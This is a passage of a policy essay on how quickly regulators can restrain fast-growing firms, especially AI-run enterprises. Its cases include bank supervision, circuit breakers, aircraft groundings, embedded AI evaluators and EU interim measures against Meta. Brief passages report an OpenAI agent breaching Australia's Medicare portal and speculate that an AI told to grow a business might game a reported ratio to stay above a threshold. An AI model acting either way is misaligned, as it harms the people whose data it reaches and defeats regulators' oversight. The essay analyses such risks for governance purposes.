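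Such a system can miss large losses, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank served technology start-ups, and its assets tripled from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, a doubling time of about 15 months. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so its capital ratios excluded the losses on them. At the end of 2022 those losses were about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's equity. Its total capital ratio was about 16%, and it still counted as well capitalised.

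On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March. That morning California's banking regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

The regulators could close the bank that quickly because they had an emergency power that did not depend on capital. The FDIC's manual lists similar grounds for taking over a bank, including that it probably cannot meet its depositors' demands. Prompt corrective action was never triggered, and its first deadline of 45 days would have been useless in a two-day run. But the closure was quick only when measured from the announcement. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had 31 open criticisms of the bank, about three times as many as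 at similar banks.

Fast growth had also helped the bank stay ahead of stricter rules for large banks. These rules applied to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but regulators averaged assets over four quarters and gave banks time to adjust. The bank passed $100 billion in 2020 but would not have faced its first official stress test, a simulation of a severe recession, until 2024.

### Circuit breakers

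US stock exchanges have the fastest triggers. If the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls 7% below its previous close, all the exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again for 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The first two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m., since the market closes at 4 p.m. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall halted trading on four days.

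Stock market circuit breakers halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set percentage, so nobody has to decide on the day whether to stop trading. Exchanges and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed on this approach after the crash of October 1987 and have changed the percentages since.

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. The circuit breakers then in force did not trigger, because they required a fall of at least 10% in the whole market. Five weeks later, on 10 June, the SEC approved a new rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes.

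The American rules in the GAO's sample took about four years on average, so five weeks was unusually fast. The exchanges drafted this rule themselves, and the SEC only had to approve it. It was also a six-month trial that covered 500 stocks and imposed little burden. A permanent rule with serious costs would have attracted more opposition and probably lawsuits.

Automatic halts can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015 a later version of the single-stock rule triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose components had stopped trading. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator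 suspended the system on the night of the second closure.

### Grounding the 737 MAX 9

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely and nobody died. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 aircraft of that type until engineers had inspected them. It approved an inspection method on 24 January, and the first aircraft returned to service two days later.

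The FAA acted on its officials' judgment that the aircraft might be unsafe, not on a numerical threshold. A law already allowed them to issue a binding order without first consulting the public or going to court. Investigators could examine the aircraft, so the FAA knew what to inspect. It also helped that the affected aircraft were a small part of the airlines' fleets.

The FAA had been much slower with the 737 MAX 8. After one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA warned pilots but let the type keep flying. That December, an internal analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the type three days later, after China and the EU had already done so. It could have grounded the type at any time in those months, and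 on this evidence an automatic trigger might have been better than discretion. But it is hard to say what the trigger would have been, because a rule that grounded every new type after one fatal crash would keep many safe aircraft on the ground.

### Orders that limit growth directly

American authorities have rarely capped a company's growth, but two of the cases come from these industries. After the door-panel accident, the FAA limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month, and it kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it to 42. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, because its managers had failed to control misconduct that included opening accounts without customers' consent. That cap lasted until June 2025.

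Both authorities tied the cap to the quality of management, reasoning that a company that could not run its existing business properly should not expand it. Such a cap could suit an AI-run enterprise well, because an authority would have to show only that the enterprise's mistakes were growing along with its sales, not that it had monopoly power. However, Wells Fargo's cap came slowly, 17 months after regulators fined the bank over the accounts.

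### Which of the conditions exist for AI-run enterprises

The quick interventions relied on some or all of four things:

- The firm had a permission that an authority could suspend.
- The authority received information continuously or at short intervals.
- A legislature had delegated the power to act before the emergency.
- Courts or appeal bodies reviewed the order afterwards, while it remained in force.

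Permission mattered to Libra and Ant Group as well. An AI-run enterprise that lends money or flies aircraft would need the same licence as anyone else and could lose it as quickly. One that sells bookkeeping or design work generally only has to register as a company. A state can revoke a company's registration for serious misconduct, as Ohio tried to do with Standard Oil, but that normally takes a lawsuit. An enterprise's model supplier or payment company could cut it off faster, but both have a commercial interest in keeping a fast-growing customer.

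Delegated powers are missing for the same reason. No agency supervises AI-run enterprises as a class, so a legislature would have to create the power first. Review afterwards would be the easiest condition to meet, since courts already review agencies' orders. Keeping an order in force during that review would be harder, as the Juul order was in force for no more than a day.

A legislature could adopt the banking model and freeze an AI-run enterprise's growth when some measure crossed a threshold. If the enterprise reported quarterly, a month after each quarter ended, the freeze could come up to four months after the crossing. In that time, a firm that doubled every six months would grow 1.6-fold, and one that doubled every three months would grow 2.5-fold, far less than either would grow during an EU antitrust case. Monthly reports would shorten the delay further and should cost little for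 a business whose accounts and decisions are already digital.

Choosing what to measure is harder. A falling capital ratio indicates a danger that nearly everyone recognises, whereas fast revenue growth mostly indicates satisfied customers. One measure closer to a bank's capital ratio would be the money or insurance an enterprise holds to pay for harm it might cause, as a share of its sales. A firm whose sales outgrew its cover would have to stop accepting new customers until it obtained more cover. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the firm. This rule would not address market power, and if the cover reflected losses only after they happened, it would share the weakness the GAO found in bank capital. An AI system told to grow the business might also learn to keep the reported ratio just above the threshold.

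### What missing reports cost

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but said the incident was "completely unacceptable".

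For about three months, then, the government had no reason to check what the agent had reached, repair the portal or warn anyone whose records were in it. Even an authority able to issue an order within a day would have acted three months late. A more harmful breach would have done its damage in that time. American banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer-security incident of their own within 36 hours, and airlines must report serious accidents immediately. California's and New York's AI laws also set reporting deadlines, but the reports go to state officials, and a foreign government has no right to them even if an agent has entered its systems.

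An AI-run enterprise might be less able than OpenAI to report a breach, because its nominal director might learn of it only when the victim called.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to voluntarily give outsiders continuous access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and cited the banking supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work.

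Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's team has six members, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

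This access can reveal things outsiders would not otherwise know. On 5 November METR estimated, from internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern that followed and calls for new regulation. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its release could help other developers speed up.

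OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

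Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

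OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also notes the lack of standards and adds that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation.

The comparison between METR and bank examiners is weakest on authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they report to an agency that can stop it from growing. METR can only publish, which can still help an authority notice a problem sooner, but no authority has a power ready to use in response.

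The evaluators also study models and safety practices, so they would not notice an AI-run enterprise that rented a model and was taking over a market. OpenAI's safety and security committee does have the power to delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony that the committee twice formally requested a delay. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

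## Interim injunctions and other orders before a final decision

Most AI-run enterprises would hold no licence that an authority could suspend, and no agency has the power to freeze their growth. But while a case continues, competition authorities and courts can quickly order almost any firm to stop a practice, reverse a recent change or put off a merger.

An interim order limits the harm that the firm can do before the final decision, although it does not shorten the case. The enforcement delay ends on the day the order becomes binding, but only for the conduct it covers. The firm remains free to grow in every other way.

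Since the authority may be wrong, legislators and courts require some evidence that the firm probably broke the law and that waiting would do damage. The amount of evidence required varies widely between countries.

### The European test

Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the European Commission enforces competition law, sets two conditions for interim orders. The Commission must find that the firm has, at first sight, broken the law, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of "serious and irreparable damage to competition". The likely bankruptcy of one start-up is therefore not enough unless the market would be less competitive without it. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that the order must also be proportionate.

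The Commission has used the power only twice since the regulation began to apply in 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 and against Meta in 2026, even though its full infringement investigations last almost four years on average, even by the shorter of the published counts.

One reason is the standard of serious and irreparable harm, which a lawyer and one of the Commission's own case managers called too burdensome in an official review cited by Kirkwood. Another is the work involved. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the Commission largely follows the same steps as in a full case, including access to the file, written replies and an oral hearing. Officials may prefer to put that effort into the final decision.

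A defeat in 2001, under the previous rules, probably made the Commission more cautious. It had ordered IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, to let competitors use the map of sales districts on which it based its German reports. A court suspended the order within a few months. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests that this experience explains much of the gap of nearly two decades before the next interim order.

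Broadcom had given six makers of set-top boxes and modems incentives to buy mainly from it. Sixteen weeks after opening the case, the Commission ordered Broadcom to stop applying those contract terms. Steptoe explains that the Commission thereby made clear that its power to issue interim orders also covers harm that builds up gradually. Broadcom appealed, but in 2020 it ended the case by making binding promises, so no court ruled on the order.

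### Meta and the rival assistants on WhatsApp

On 15 October 2025 Meta published new terms for the interface that connects other companies' systems to WhatsApp. Businesses use the interface mostly for customer service, but OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller AI companies had used it to offer general-purpose chatbots inside the app. The new terms banned these chatbots, immediately for newcomers and from 15 January 2026 for companies already on WhatsApp, as Verdict reports. From then on Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, was the only one available.

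Italy's competition authority acted first. Since July 2025 it had been investigating how Meta built Meta AI into WhatsApp. On 25 November it added the new terms to that case and began the procedure for an interim order. Meta had a week to submit its arguments, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) announced the order on 24 December, 29 days after the procedure began and three weeks before existing chatbots would have lost access.

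In Brazil, two AI start-ups, Luzia and Zapia, asked the competition authority, CADE, for an interim order in November. CADE granted it in January, but a federal court suspended it ten days later, on 22 January, as Digital Policy Alert's *Federal District Court suspended Administrative Council for Economic Defense preventive measure* records. The order later came back into force, and CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld it on 4 March.

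The Commission opened its own proceedings on 4 December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) set out its first objections on 9 February. The Commission thought WhatsApp was probably dominant among consumer messaging apps and that Meta was probably abusing that position by shutting out competing assistants.

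Meta replied on 2 March, and two days later it replaced the ban with a fee. The Commission decided that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and it sent new objections on 15 April (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). It also took over the Italian part of the case. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October.

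| Date | Step | Days since the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta announces the ban | 0 |
| 4 December 2025 | Commission opens proceedings | 50 |
| 24 December 2025 | Italy announces its order | 70 |
| 15 January 2026 | Ban reaches existing chatbots | 92 |
| 9 February 2026 | Commission's first objections | 117 |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta replaces the ban with a fee | 140 |
| 15 April 2026 | Commission's second objections | 182 |
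| 9 June 2026 | Commission's order | 237 |
| 13 July 2026 | ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp | 271 |

The Commission issued its order 237 days after the policy and 187 days after opening the case. The binding restraint thus came just under eight months after the conduct, whereas a final decision against a dominant firm takes 5.6 years on average. In 237 days, a firm that doubles every six months grows about 2.5-fold, and one that doubles every three months grows sixfold.

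### What the fee cost the Commission

When Meta replaced its ban with a fee, the Commission had to redo part of its work. The findings about WhatsApp's dominance still held, but the February objections concerned a ban that no longer existed. Officials had to work out whether competitors could afford the fee, put their conclusion in writing and give Meta another chance to reply.

The Commission issued the order 55 days after its second objections. If it had moved as quickly after the first objections, it would have issued the order in early April. On that assumption, the fee delayed the order by roughly 65 days, more than a quarter of the total. This estimate may be somewhat high, because the second round could build on the first.

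Brazil had less trouble with the same tactic because its order was already in force when Meta began to charge. CADE treated the fee as a breach of that order. Meta argued that the order prohibited it only from excluding chatbots, not from charging them a reasonable price. CADE's tribunal replied that competitors had to be able to operate as they had before, without extra charges, and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais (roughly $50,000) a day until Meta complied.

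A fine of that size hardly matters to Meta, whose revenue was about $200 billion in 2025. The Commission can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance, which for Meta would be around $27 million a day.

Italy's order was the quickest of the three, but Meta responded by charging competitors there for continued access, as Norton Rose Fulbright notes. The wording of an interim order therefore matters about as much as its timing. A firm can comply with a ban on one clause by writing a different one. It has less room to do this if the order requires a result, as the Commission's eventually did when it made Meta restore the terms that applied on a particular date.

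### Whether the rivals returned, and the appeal

ChatGPT has been back on WhatsApp in the European Economic Area since 13 July, almost exactly six months after Meta removed it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. L'Informaticien's *ChatGPT de nouveau disponible sur WhatsApp dans l'UE* adds that OpenAI introduced it gradually and that access depends on the country code of the user's phone number. Meta had also removed Microsoft's Copilot and the search assistant Perplexity in January.

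Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, which represents the company. An appeal does not by itself suspend the order. Because Broadcom settled, the judgment will be the first on the power to order interim measures under the 2003 regulation.

Meta objects that the order lets some of the world's largest companies use a product for free while ordinary European businesses pay for it. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company calling this "regulatory overreach". Meta also argued that chatbots strain its systems and that their makers do not need WhatsApp to reach customers. The Commission rejected all these arguments in the full decision, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

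Meta's position is fairly strong with respect to OpenAI, which can hardly call WhatsApp indispensable when ChatGPT kept growing without it. OpenAI reported that 50 million people were using ChatGPT through WhatsApp, so the channel was not trivial. But the number of Europeans using ChatGPT's search feature still grew by 17% between the six months to March 2026 and the six months to September, although ChatGPT was off WhatsApp for more than half of the second period.

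The argument is weaker for small companies such as Luzia, which have no famous app of their own to fall back on. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Teresa Ribera, who heads EU competition policy, named Luzia and Poke among the assistants that users had been able to reach through WhatsApp (Ribera, 2026). She also feared that the market could tip, meaning that one firm would gain a lead that the others could not reverse. The order does not distinguish by size, so OpenAI gets the same protection as a start-up.

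Meta's earlier conduct made the Commission's task easier. A dominant firm that has never let competitors use its facilities can usually refuse access unless the facilities are indispensable to them. Steptoe explains that the threshold is lower if the firm opened its facilities to others and then withdrew access. The Commission could also describe its order as restoring what Meta had done voluntarily until recently.

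The Digital Markets Act would not have helped, even though Meta is a gatekeeper and the Act allows interim measures. Steptoe points out that the Commission can impose them under the Act only if a gatekeeper appears to have broken one of the listed duties, and none of those duties covers AI assistants on a business interface. The older, more general law did apply to this product, which the Act's drafters had not foreseen.

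The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, but for no more than three years, so it may expire in June 2029 before the case ends. If the case takes the average 5.6 years, it will end in 2031, and even a commitment decision that took the average time would come several months after the order expires. Under the regulation, the Commission can renew an interim order, but it would have to justify doing so. With competitors back on WhatsApp, officials may also feel less pressure to finish the case.

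### American preliminary injunctions

The Commission issues its own interim orders, and a firm that objects has to go to court. In the United States, the authority normally has to persuade a judge first. The usual test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a Supreme Court case about whether the navy's sonar training harmed whales. A plaintiff must show four things:

- It is likely to win the case.
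- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides favours it.
- An injunction would be in the public interest.

The lower courts had accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was too lenient.

The FTC has an easier test under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. A court weighs the agency's likelihood of success and the interests on both sides to decide whether an injunction would serve the public. The FTC does not have to prove irreparable harm separately. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board must meet the ordinary four-part test because the board's statute did not clearly set a different one. Merging companies have since argued that the FTC should have to meet the four-part test too, though its statute is more explicit about the test courts should apply.

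Section 13(b) works well against mergers because the judge only has to keep two separate companies from combining. Companies that lose at this stage usually abandon the deal, because few will hold it together through another year or more of litigation. A contested injunction takes about seven months, roughly as long as the Commission's order against Meta took, but the companies have to stay separate in the meantime.

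American authorities rarely seek such orders against a firm that is already dominant. The government asked for none in the recent monopoly cases against Google's search business and Meta. A judge did issue one against Microsoft in December 1997, less than two months after the Justice Department accused the company of violating an earlier settlement. The order barred Microsoft from requiring computer makers to install its browser with Windows, but an appeals court overturned it the following June. The court held that the judge had given Microsoft no proper warning and had probably misread the settlement.

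Napster is the main counterexample among the fast-growing firms described earlier. A preliminary injunction ended its free service, and the record companies won it without a full trial because their right under copyright law was clear. The legal claim in a monopoly case is seldom that clear at the start.

### Keeping merged businesses apart

If a deal closes before anyone can block it, a court or an authority can order the buyer to hold the new business separate, with its own managers, prices and records, until the case ends. The two firms already have one owner, but the new business can still be sold later.

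The dispute over the supermarket chain Whole Foods shows why interim injunctions matter. In August 2007, a judge refused the US Federal Trade Commission's request to stop Whole Foods from buying its rival Wild Oats, and the deal closed that month. An appeals court reversed the ruling almost a year later, but by then Whole Foods had closed or converted many of the Wild Oats stores. The commission settled in 2009 for the sale of the Wild Oats name and 32 stores, several of which were no longer open.

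Dechert notes that a group of states won a preliminary injunction in 2026 against Nexstar, the country's largest owner of local television stations. Nexstar had completed its purchase of a competitor, Tegna, that March with federal approval. Within weeks, a federal judge in California ordered Nexstar to keep the Tegna business separate. States cannot use section 13(b), so they had to meet the stricter ordinary test, which includes showing irreparable harm. The case shows that courts can still act quickly on a merger under that test.

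The Commission can issue similar orders under its merger rules. In August 2021 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, completed its purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests, while the Commission was still reviewing the deal. That October the Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate. Almost three years later the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the deal, a judgment that also ended its review of Microsoft and Inflection. The order was meant to last for months, but it had bound Illumina for most of those three years without a valid legal basis.

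Hold-separate orders could be less effective against an AI-run buyer. Much of the time spent merging two companies goes into moving staff, reconciling records and teaching people new systems. If software does most of that work, a buyer might absorb a digital business within days of closing, and an order issued three weeks later would preserve little. Authorities would then rely more on stopping deals before they close.

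### Should interim orders be easier to get?

The Commission has consulted on relaxing the legal test in Article 8, shortening the procedure, or doing both. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, supports making interim orders easier to impose. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research organisation, opposes this.

Supporters of interim orders point to late decisions, such as the one on Google Shopping. Kirkwood summarises the argument of the researcher Carla Farinhas that digital markets tend to concentrate around a single firm, which means long investigations allow harmful practices to become established. Officials have used the power to issue interim orders twice in 22 years, so it does little to deter anyone.

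ICLE replies that the Commission would more often restrain firms that had done nothing wrong. It is hard to tell aggressive competition from unlawful exclusion while events are still unfolding, especially in markets that change quickly. A firm might drop a product that customers would have liked rather than risk an order. Some temporary orders are permanent in practice, because a firm that has had to redesign a product or share its technology cannot undo this if it later wins. The judge who suspended the IMS Health order was worried about this.

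ICLE's best argument is about reversibility, but it supports treating orders differently more than it supports a high threshold for all of them. If Meta wins, it can close the interface again, having lost some fees and perhaps some users of its own assistant. IMS Health, by contrast, could not have erased its competitors' knowledge of its map. Authorities could accept weaker evidence for orders that are easy to undo and demand stronger evidence for the rest. Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can easily correct also supports this approach. American courts limit the harm from mistakes by requiring most plaintiffs, though not the federal government, to post a bond that can compensate a wrongly restrained firm. The EU has no equivalent for the Commission's orders.

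Several countries already have a less demanding test than Article 8.

| Authority or court | Evidence of a violation | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Apparent infringement | Serious and irreparable harm to competition |
| France | Practice likely to be unlawful | Serious and immediate harm to the economy, a sector, consumers or the complainant |
| Germany, since 2021 | Infringement more likely than not | A need to protect competition, or imminent serious harm to another firm |
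| United Kingdom | Reasonable suspicion | Significant damage to particular persons, or harm to the public interest |
| US courts, ordinary test | Likely success | Likely irreparable harm to the plaintiff |
| US courts, FTC cases | Likelihood of success | None separately; the court weighs the interests involved |

France uses its power to issue interim orders the most. In April 2020, about five months after press publishers complained, its competition authority ordered Google to negotiate with them over payment for showing their articles. An appeals court largely upheld the order that October. Google did not comply promptly, and in 2021 the authority fined it €500 million for failing to negotiate in good faith.

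Italy is the more useful comparison for reform because its competition authority also found a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, the standard the Commission has to meet, but took 29 days instead of 187. It was faster partly because it already had a case open against Meta and had to consider only its own market. Norton Rose Fulbright attributes the speed of national authorities to lower legal and procedural thresholds, but in Italy, allowing only a week for written arguments clearly saved more time than a softer definition of harm would have. Norton Rose Fulbright thinks the Commission is more likely to propose shorter steps than a much lower legal threshold, and on this evidence that would be the better choice.

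If the court rejects Meta's appeal and upholds the order, Houthoff expects opponents of reform to have a good argument that the existing power is adequate. Annulling the order would strengthen the case for changing the law. Even a win for the Commission would not settle whether eight months is fast enough.

### Stopping conduct is easier than stopping growth

An eight-month delay is manageable when a firm's revenue doubles every six months. An authority that wanted an order in force before revenue reached $10 billion could start proceedings when revenue was about $4 billion. A full case takes 45 months, so the authority would have to start when revenue was $55 million and the firm was one of thousands of its size.

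An authority needs a violation to justify an interim order, and growing fast through low prices and good service is not a violation. In an EU abuse case, the authority would also have to show that the firm was already dominant, so such orders are hardest to obtain while the firm is still easy to restrain.

If an authority had evidence of a violation and asked a court to stop the enterprise from taking new customers, the enterprise would have a strong defence under any test that balances both sides' interests, unless its growth came from the violation. It would lose sales that it could never recover, and customers who wanted to buy would be turned away. Judges are also most comfortable with orders that restore a recent state of affairs, as Ribera stressed when she described the Meta order. If the growth came from exclusive contracts or price-fixing, for example, an order ending them would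 slow the sales that depended on them. An order could also block the purchase of competitors.

An AI-run enterprise could probably change its conduct faster than Meta did. If the enterprise answered every set of objections with new terms the same day, an authority that had to restart its procedure each time would never finish. Brazil's approach would work better, because it uses one early order that requires a result and imposes a daily fine for falling short.

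Small AI-run enterprises are more likely to benefit from interim orders than to be bound by them. They would depend on messaging apps, marketplaces and model suppliers owned by much larger companies, some of which would sell competing services. An AI-run bookkeeping firm that lost its main channel to customers would be in much the same position as Luzia, and an order restoring its access would help it keep growing.

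## Shorter procedures, legal presumptions and AI tools for regulators

An interim order covers only the conduct in dispute and can expire before the main case ends. A shorter case would bring a binding decision sooner and let an innocent firm clear its name sooner. Authorities can shorten cases by dropping steps, having less to prove, or giving some of the work to AI.

### The revision of EU antitrust procedure

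Regulation 1/2003 dates from a time when investigators mostly copied paper. The Commission adopted 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024), or about 11 a year. Its evaluation of the regulation, which began in March 2022 and ended in September 2024, found the rules largely effective but some procedures inefficient. In July 2025 the European Commission consulted on several ways to speed up cases, besides changing the test and procedure for interim measures:

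- Evidence. The Commission could order firms to preserve data, inspect business records wherever they are stored, and summon people to answer questions.
- Access to the file. A firm's outside advisers could read confidential documents that the firm itself may not see.
- Commitments. A firm that wanted to settle would have to make a binding offer by a deadline.
- Complaints. The Commission would no longer owe every formal complainant a reasoned decision when it rejects a complaint.

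Access to the file is slow because the file includes documents from competitors and customers, who first have to remove their business secrets. Hogan Lovells' *A new pitch for EU Antitrust*, which summarises the replies to the consultation, reports that this takes hundreds of hours in a medium-sized case, and that in a large one it takes thousands of hours and costs hundreds of thousands of euros. Much of this work would be unnecessary if outside lawyers and economists could read the originals under a duty of confidentiality.

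Of the 23 respondents who assessed this idea in detail, 14 preferred a version in which the firm also receives edited copies of the documents cited against it. They pointed out that outside advisers cannot always judge a document without their client's help. This version would still save time, and the Commission would have to prove just as much as before.

A deadline for commitments could have shortened the Google Shopping case, in which the Commission spent May 2012 to September 2014 negotiating commitments that it then rejected. Respondents worried that a firm might have to make its offer before it understood the accusations, and that the Commission would be unable to accept a better offer later.

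The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with consultation of the Parliament in late 2026 and agreement among member states in 2027 and 2028, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). In February 2026, Ribera said that the analysis of options would last until September (Bonini, 2026, in *Competition*). The Commission's competition newsroom listed a speech of 17 September 2026 but no proposal, so the Commission had probably not published one by then. Even on the original timetable, the reform would take five to six years from the start of the evaluation, longer than the average prohibition case.

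### Deadlines

None of the options would give the Commission a deadline for finishing a case, although some respondents proposed fixed timetables, as Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) notes.

Two American cases against Google suggest how much a court's timetable can matter. The Justice Department's search case took more than 45 months from the complaint to the ruling that Google had broken the law. Its advertising technology case took less than 27, from January 2023 to April 2025. The department filed the second case in the Eastern District of Virginia, where judges are known for setting early trial dates and keeping to them. The cases also differed in other ways, and the government may have learned from the search case. A firm that doubled every six months would grow about 22-fold in the shorter period and about 190-fold in the longer one.

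A deadline also needs a consequence if the authority misses it. In EU merger review, the consequence is that the deal can go ahead, which puts pressure on officials. In *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), ACT, a partly Apple-funded trade association for small software companies, asks the US Congress to set deadlines for completing second requests. ACT cites Japan, where an in-depth review lasts at most 120 days from notification or 90 days from the companies' full reply to an information request.

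In a case against a dominant firm, the same rule would reward stalling, because the firm would escape if it held out until the deadline. Legislators could pause the clock while the firm had yet to supply requested information, as EU merger rules do. They could also copy American banking law and make officials justify each extension in writing.

Review deadlines tend to push work into the period before the formal review begins. ACT praises the Commission for clearing Nvidia's purchase of the start-up Run:ai in about two months, but Nvidia had announced the deal eight months before the clearance.

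### Presumptions that shift the burden of proof

Under a legal presumption, an authority proves one fact and the court then assumes another unless the firm rebuts it. The best-known example in competition law comes from *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), a case about a merger that would have given one bank at least 30% of the local market. The Supreme Court held that if a merger creates a firm with an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration, courts should block it unless the companies clearly show that it is unlikely to harm competition.

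Later courts made the presumption easier to rebut. The government first presents market shares. The companies then offer evidence that the shares are misleading, for example because new competitors could easily enter the market. If they succeed, the government has to persuade the court with further evidence, and it carries the ultimate burden of proof throughout.

The American agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, which ACT criticises and which were still in place in June 2026, set numerical thresholds for the presumption. They measure concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The presumption applies if a merger would raise this index by more than 100 and either bring it above 1,800 or give the merged firm more than 30% of the market.

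A merger between firms with shares of a% and b% raises the index by 2ab. If a firm with 25% of the market buys one with 8%, the index rises by 400 and the presumption applies. If it buys a start-up with 1%, the index rises by only 50 and the presumption does not apply, even if the start-up is doubling in size every three months. The presumption therefore does not cover small, fast-growing targets that might have become serious rivals.

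The presumption means the government doesn't have to prove in detail how a merger would raise prices, though it usually offers such evidence anyway. The government still has to define the market, which is often the main dispute and was where the FTC's case against Meta failed. Even with the presumption, a contested merger case takes about seven months in court. The presumption does more to improve the government's chances of winning than to speed up the case, although companies that expect to lose may give up earlier.

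A presumption based on a buyer's size would avoid the argument about markets. A 2021 bill by Senator Amy Klobuchar would have required companies worth more than $100 billion to justify their larger acquisitions, but Congress did not pass it. No similar presumption applies to growth without acquisitions. EU courts generally presume that a firm with at least half of a market is dominant, but the Commission must still prove that the firm abused its position.

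Presumptions save time by leaving out evidence, and sometimes that evidence would have changed the result. In November 2024 the UK's CMA provisionally found that American Express Global Business Travel's purchase of a rival, CWT, would harm competition. The CMA reversed that finding in February 2025, after further evidence showed that CWT was a weaker competitor than it had thought, and cleared the deal in March.

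ACT presents this case as a year of delay caused by relying too much on market structure. But if the CMA had been forced to decide in November, it would probably have blocked a deal it later judged harmless. The CMA's own review took about nine months. The US Justice Department also sued the companies, then dropped the lawsuit in July 2025.

### What AI can and cannot speed up

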